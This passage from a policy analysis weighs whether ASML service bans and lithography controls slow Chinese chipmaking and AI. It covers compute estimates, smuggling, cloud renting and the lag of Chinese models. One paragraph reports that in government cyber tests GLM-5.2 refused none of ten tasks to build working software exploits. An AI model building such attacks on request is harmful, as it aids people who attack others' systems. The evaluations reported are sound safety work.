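Gilli and colleagues, who do not discuss a service ban directly, argue that an engineer who takes a machine apart can learn how a component works and see some design choices, but not how thousands of suppliers make the parts or how ASML gets them to work together. That knowledge is spread over too many people for a few recruits to bring it with them. They point out that China has so far failed to match even the immersion machines of the late 2000s. Chinese fabs have been importing immersion machines since at least 2012, so access to the hardware was evidently not enough to copy it.

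PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* relays a claim from The National Interest, an American magazine, that Chinese engineers broke an older ASML machine while trying to reverse-engineer it. They reportedly called in ASML's technicians, who worked out that someone had taken the machine apart and tried to put it back together. ASML has not confirmed this. If it happened, it supports Gilli and colleagues' view that the machines are hard to copy, but it also means that ASML's presence did not prevent the attempt.

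Operating data might reveal something that a dismantled machine cannot, because it records how the lens, stage and light source behave together over months of production. It still wouldn't teach a Chinese supplier to polish the lens. The sceptics are therefore more convincing about building new machines than about maintaining old ones. If ASML left, Chinese companies could recruit whole teams of its local service engineers, who already know how to diagnose and repair the existing machines. Those skills might be very useful to SMIC, though of little use to a company designing new machines.

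### What happened when American engineers left

The closest precedent for a halt in servicing began in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew staff from advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC introduced its N+2 process in 2023 and N+3 in 2025. YMTC also lost its American support, but CSIS still ranks it among China's two dominant memory makers. Neither company collapsed, though both might have grown faster if the engineers had stayed.

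In early 2025, something went wrong during annual maintenance at SMIC, and the company also found faults in newly installed equipment. The problems persisted for over a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the maintenance failure had made SMIC's processes less precise and lowered its yield, The Edge Singapore reports. He expected the effects to last another four to five months, according to GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025).

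SMIC had forecast that revenue would grow by 6 to 8 per cent that quarter, but it grew by 1.8 per cent, to $2.25 billion, about $90–140 million less than forecast. For the following quarter SMIC forecast a fall of 4 to 6 per cent, when others had projected a rise of about 8 per cent. Its factories kept running, at 89.6 per cent of capacity, up 4.1 percentage points from the previous quarter, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhao Haijun, CEO of SMIC* (2025). The company shipped 15 per cent more wafers, at a lower average price. TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2025) puts SMIC's revenue growth over the year at 28 per cent.

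Notebookcheck's *SMIC faces yield issues as U.S. sanctions limit tool servicing* attributes the yield problems to the export controls, because SMIC's engineers had to do maintenance that some of them were not formally qualified to do. This is a reasonable guess, but Zhao did not say so, and maintenance also goes wrong in fabs with full support. SMIC's filings are also inconclusive. Its *2025 Annual Report* names shortages of parts, software and service support as a risk, but in a standard list that also includes exchange rates.

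Losing ASML would probably do more damage than SMIC suffered when the American companies left. Those companies make etching, deposition and measuring tools, for which Chinese fabs have at least some local substitutes, and ASML kept servicing the lithography machines. But SMIC had little warning in October 2022, whereas it would have months to prepare for a ban under the MATCH Act.

Fujian Jinhua and Russia's fabs are less useful comparisons. Jinhua, a Chinese DRAM start-up, lost its American suppliers after BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018, before it had reached volume production, and its plans stalled. Losing suppliers' engineers does more damage to a fab that is still installing and tuning its equipment than to one with years of experience, so a service ban might be more likely to stop new Chinese fabs than old ones. Russian fabs lost most Western support after the invasion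 of Ukraine in 2022, but they make chips of about 90 nm and larger, for which dry machines are enough. Their output would therefore be little evidence of whether a fab can keep an immersion machine aligned for multiple patterning without outside support.

### What Chinese fabs already do without ASML

ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on the machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but not upgrades that improve them much. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware, SMIC and other chipmakers have instead been adding second-hand parts to their NXT machines. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts, some of which came from dismantled machines outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. Tom's Hardware notes that officials would struggle to tell an ordinary replacement part from an upgrade.

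So a small repair trade independent of ASML already exists, which weakens both predictions. Supporters of a ban cannot assume that the machines would go unrepaired. And if local engineers can already open a machine, replace its stage and recalibrate it, ASML's departure would give them less new access than @lithos_graphein suggests. But these engineers have so far worked on machines that ASML also maintains, and nobody has shown that they could maintain one without ASML.

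The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that favours ending service at advanced fabs, counts 343 immersion machines imported since 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 belong to the NXT:1980 family, so a fab could strip one to repair several others. NXT:1980Di machines are also readily available second-hand. Tom's Hardware cautions that outsiders cannot reconstruct the group's numbers from ASML's accounts, and that it is unclear how many of the machines still run.

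There seems to be no public estimate of the spare parts that Chinese fabs hold. According to an article from The Economist in The Straits Times, ASML says that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. ASML was denying that EUV parts had reached China, but if it does the same for immersion machines, fabs have had few chances to stockpile parts without ASML noticing. A new law would give Chinese fabs a reason to stockpile. If Trump signed the House version on 20 December 2026, they would have until at least August 2027 to order lasers, sensors and stages, subject to whatever the Dutch would still license. They could also buy complete machines and keep some as spares.

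### How fast the fleet might shrink

The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that China has 340 working immersion machines when service ends, gets no more, and permanently loses a fixed share of the remaining machines each year. Both failure rates are invented. The 5 per cent rate assumes that local engineers can fix nearly everything, and the 25 per cent rate assumes that they often cannot.

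| Years after service ends | Working machines, 5 per cent lost a year | Working machines, 25 per cent lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 340 |
| 1 | 323 | 255 |
| 2 | 307 | 191 |
| 3 | 292 | 143 |
| 5 | 263 | 81 |

At the lower rate, China would still have many more machines after five years than it had at the end of 2023, and the ban would have achieved little. At the higher rate, it would lose three-quarters of the fleet. But SMIC needs only about 58 machines to run all its capacity at 7 nm and below, and the fleet would take just over six years to shrink to that number. If the Chinese government prioritized advanced chips, the early losses would reduce production of 28 nm chips and memory.

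However, advanced fabs need the most precise machines, and a machine can lose that precision long before it fails. If, after five years at the higher rate, only half of the 81 machines still working were accurate enough for multiple patterning, SMIC would have at most about 40 suitable machines, or 70 per cent of what it needs. The machines also belong to different companies, and moving one from a memory fab to SMIC would mean reinstalling it without ASML's help.

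A real fleet would decline less smoothly. Young machines break down less, so losses might start slowly and speed up as stocks of parts ran out. Still, the failure rate matters much more in this calculation than whether the fleet has 300 or 350 machines.

### Where better evidence could come from

ASML probably has the best evidence already. Since at least 2024 it has had to service a limited number of machines in China without American parts. If those machines have been out of action much longer than similar ones with full support, the number of working machines would probably fall quickly if all servicing stopped. If there is little difference, Chinese fabs may be able to keep their machines running. ASML could give the Dutch government the downtime figures in confidence, along with the share of repairs that need a part only it can supply.

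SMIC could clear up the 2025 incident by saying which equipment failed and who was working on it. If a ban ends servicing in August 2027, IO+'s prediction implies that yields would be visibly worse between August 2028 and February 2029. This would be fairly easy to check because, although SMIC doesn't publish yields, the 2025 failure showed up in its revenue within a quarter.

@lithos_graphein's fear would be harder to test. If he is right, Aishengna's machines should improve faster once its engineers have access to ASML's, particularly in overlay. But the MATCH Act would stop sales at about the same time as service, and Triolo would expect faster progress just because fabs had to use Chinese machines. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to know whether Aishengna's designers were working from ASML's data.

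## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

Lithography controls can hold back Chinese AI only through several steps. Fabs without EUV machines print less dense chips, so Huawei gets weaker processors or fewer of them. Chinese developers then have less computing power, and their models may turn out worse. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
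| Fabs without EUV machines print less dense chips | Measurements of SMIC's and TSMC's chips | Strong |
| Less dense chips reduce China's output of AI computing power | Production estimates, in which memory is the tighter limit for now | Moderate |
| Lower output leaves Chinese developers short | Estimates and developers' remarks, blurred by imported and rented chips | Moderate |
| The shortage makes Chinese models worse | A lag of four to eight months, with nothing to compare it to | Weak |
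| Worse models limit the Chinese military | Almost nothing public | Very weak |

### China's share of AI computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory, so it understates the usefulness of a chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of answering users' requests.

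ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it can identify:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
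| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the needs of Chinese models, was nearly the same, though ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

Chips from Chinese designers make up half of the computing power in China, or 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's processors account for about 700,000 of these, and TSMC made many of their dies. If TSMC had made all of Huawei's dies, Chinese fabs could have made only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of the computing power in the country. The true share is probably higher, because SMIC also made some of Huawei's Ascend dies.

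Other estimates are lower because they count fewer sources of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, against 72 per cent in the United States. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

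China's own figures are harder to compare. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from a Chinese industry conference that put national AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, roughly the capacity of 800,000 H100s at the same numerical precision. It is unclear what that figure includes.

Large training runs also need many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

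### What Chinese developers say about shortage

In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* reported that industry leaders were playing down the idea that China would soon overtake the United States, and pointing to the gap in computing power. Such remarks are weak evidence by themselves, because executives may want subsidies or an excuse for lagging behind.

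Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, answered investors' questions in July 2026, and a transcript leaked. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but estimates that for training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips.

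That allocation is small, but it may be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day if most of the work went to DeepSeek's smaller model. He puts demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion, leaving out the free chat service. This counts against the American Enterprise Institute's claim that the controls deprive Chinese labs of the computing power they need to serve the global public. DeepSeek's low prices also suggest that it has enough chips, since a company desperate for them would have reason to charge more. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a long run cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices and $85 at the prices of Anthropic, an American developer, although Anthropic's models got further.

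The shortage seems to hurt mainly in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blames the difficulty on Chinese chips' buggy, poorly documented software and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Their continued smuggling and renting of Nvidia chips is better evidence of a shortage than what they say in interviews.

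Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The company named memory as the main bottleneck, and its description of the chips fits Huawei's older 910B. Cunningham considers the account technically plausible but impossible to verify, because Meituan did not publish how long the run took or how often machines failed. LongCat scores well below the leading models on independent benchmarks.

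Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports the most optimistic Chinese claim, that domestic chip companies led by Huawei have largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the chips. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 contradicts the claim, at least for training.

### How far Chinese models lag

Most leading Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them, while most leading American models are closed. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An Epoch AI page with older data gives a gap of three months.

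Two government bodies have run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, tests cyber skills along with software, science and mathematics. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) published its DeepSeek result in May, and its GLM-5.2 results appear in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

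| Tester | Model | What it tested | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap on those tasks has narrowed. It warns against applying the result to other skills and says it does not predict whether open models will match the jump that two American models made in April 2026.

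The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends a good deal on the test. On public mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 does about as well as the best American models. On a software test that CAISI wrote and never published, it scored 42 per cent, against 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data may already contain the answers. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the real lag would be nearer eight months than four.

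### Why a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. A lag of six months could be entirely due to the controls, or it could have existed without them.

The lag also measures only the best model each side has released, not how many people can use it or how many experiments its developer can run. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A shortage of chips might be one reason, but lower prices and a different market would have the same effect.

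Chinese models released up to mid-2026 came mostly from developers that had Nvidia chips, or Huawei Ascend chips built from TSMC dies and Korean memory, so SMIC's lack of EUV machines could hardly have slowed them. Huawei will probably use up its foreign dies and stockpiled memory in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that turning a wafer into a finished processor takes five months, while JP Morgan estimates eight. Developers then have to install the chips and train on them, so the first models that depend on SMIC's newest process will probably appear in 2027. Until then, a short lag behind American models is weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of the lithography controls.

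### Why a shortage doesn't show that lithography caused it

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank arguing against chip sales to China, says that controls on chipmaking equipment prevent Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. This is plausible for equipment as a whole, but lithography is only part of that equipment, and Chinese developers are short of chips for other reasons too. The US government restricts sales of Nvidia's best processors and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing has also discouraged some purchases, restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025.

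Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM. Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Transistor density, which depends on lithography, mainly affects the computing power per gigabyte. Lithography matters for memory too, but it isn't CXMT's immediate bottleneck.

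Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold by 2028. Being denied EUV machines would then account for much more of China's disadvantage than it does now.

### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

China's legal purchases of Nvidia chips hid much of the effect of the lithography controls. Nvidia could sell the A100 to China until October 2022. It could then sell the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the banned chips but had slower connections to other chips, until October 2023. Chinese customers later bought about 1.5 million H20s. Legal purchases like these gave China some 460,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what its own fabs would have contributed if TSMC had made all of Huawei's dies. Nvidia has since stopped selling the more powerful H200 to China, although Eastland reports that sales of less advanced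 chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and another from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, and the ranges overlap.

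The first method relies on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but plausible rates range from 10 to 80 per cent. A single case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies can generally rent chips in foreign data centres without breaking US export law, and ChinaTalk thinks this is their largest single source of computing power. Its size is also the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is too wide to be of much use. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems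 weak, since a run inside one Malaysian data centre sends little data back to China until it finishes, so the chips might matter as much for training as for inference.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that starts to block Chinese companies from remotely using clusters large enough to train advanced models. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict remote access further.

### Efficient training and learning from US models

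Chinese developers get good results with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many. Yet DeepSeek's model, released four months later, scored only 3.5 points lower on the index, at 146.5 against 150.0.

Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of itself for each token. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but activates about 48 billion at a time. A common approximation for training computation is:

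operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Meituan's model, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, needed about 10²⁵ operations. A model that used all its parameters for every token would need 33 times as many. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s might need five days. The final training run may be a fifth or less of the total computation, because a lab has to try many designs first.

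The controls may have caused some of Chinese developers' gains in efficiency, since a shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to use fewer of them. If so, the controls partly undid their own effect. But American developers use the same methods, and Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so efficiency alone is unlikely to give China a lasting advantage.

Chinese labs may also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than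 eight weeks before GLM-5.2 appeared, which left little time for distillation, though perhaps enough for the last stage of training.

If distillation is common, it would help explain how Chinese models stay only a few months behind with a fraction of the computing power. It would also mean that the short lag depends on access to American models, which American companies could restrict without any change to the lithography rules.

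### What EUV machines might have changed

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what China would have today if the Dutch government had let ASML deliver EUV machines from 2019, but Epoch AI's production figures allow a rough estimate for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. About 330,000 come from 910C processors, which probably use TSMC dies, so SMIC's process affects only the remaining 550,000. The table assumes that memory would still limit the number of processors, and that each processor's speed would rise in proportion to transistor density.

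| SMIC's process in 2026 | Million transistors per mm² | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3, as now | 113 | 880,000 | 4% |
| Level with TSMC's 5 nm | 138 | 1.0 million | 4% |
| Level with TSMC's best 3 nm process | 224 | 1.4 million | 6% |

Even the last row is generous, because SMIC trailed TSMC before 2019 and BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020, which would have made it hard to get the American tools and engineers that an EUV production line needs. Faster processors would also often be idle while waiting for data unless Huawei improved their memory. But the table leaves out any benefit to CXMT from EUV machines and any AI chips that SMIC could have made before 2026.

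The effect of the controls would grow over time. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of 1.6 nm-class logic, giving it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2028 chip will probably have about 137 million. With EUV machines, China could have tried to follow Nvidia to denser chips.

Published counterfactuals mostly concern memory and finished chips. Epoch AI models two scenarios that keep the EUV ban in place. It calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China supplies to it, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory makers instead reached 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devoted 30 per cent to HBM, Huawei's output would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce two years earlier.

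According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, the country would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The gain would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China now has, including what it rents. Decisions about chip sales could therefore change China's position within a year by more than EUV machines would have in 2026.

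### Military use

The Dutch government justifies its rules on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to military systems, and American officials give similar reasons. But there seems to be no public count of the AI processors the Chinese military uses, and no public case of a chip traced from an ASML machine to a Chinese weapon or command system. Nieuwsuur's report on ASML shipments to customers linked to the defence industry concerned older, generic parts. The American Enterprise Institute calls the trade in immersion machines an urgent national security problem, but the harms it describes are mostly the loss of American leverage and AI leadership.

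The cyber tests provide the best public evidence on a militarily useful skill. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them. Chinese forces could presumably use such a model, but so could anyone else who downloads it.

A military may also need far fewer chips than a commercial AI industry. One per cent of the computing power inside China would be about 18,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's reported Huawei allocation is roughly 10,000, if each of the 4,000 Nvidia chips is worth two and a half H100s. The state could probably reserve that much for the armed forces even during a severe shortage. Controls on lithography might therefore slow China's AI companies considerably but have little effect on the military's most important projects. They would matter more if military AI came to depend on very large models that only a well-supplied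 industry can train.

### What data would settle the question

Cloud companies hold the most useful missing data on China's computing power. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers how much of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. If a rule required providers to identify their customers and report the totals, the least certain part of China's total could be counted instead of estimated.

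Chinese developers could help show how the controls have affected training by publishing how long their runs took, what share of the chips' speed they used and how many runs failed. Without such figures, the best comparison is between models that Chinese labs trained on domestic chips and models that similar labs trained on Nvidia's. Meituan's LongCat is the clearest example of a model trained on domestic chips, but Meituan has less experience than DeepSeek, so LongCat's weaker results may have little to do with the chips. Two models from the same lab, one trained on each kind of chip, would be much better evidence.

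The lag of Chinese models in 2027 will help show whether the equipment controls are slowing Chinese AI, if testers keep measuring it with the same unpublished tasks. If the lag grows after Huawei runs out of foreign dies and memory, and grows most at labs without Nvidia chips, the controls are probably having an effect. But if Congress passes both the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, Chinese labs will lose access to rented chips at about the same time as Chinese fabs lose access to new immersion machines. Researchers would then need monthly figures on rented chips, HBM output and SMIC's wafers to separate the effects.
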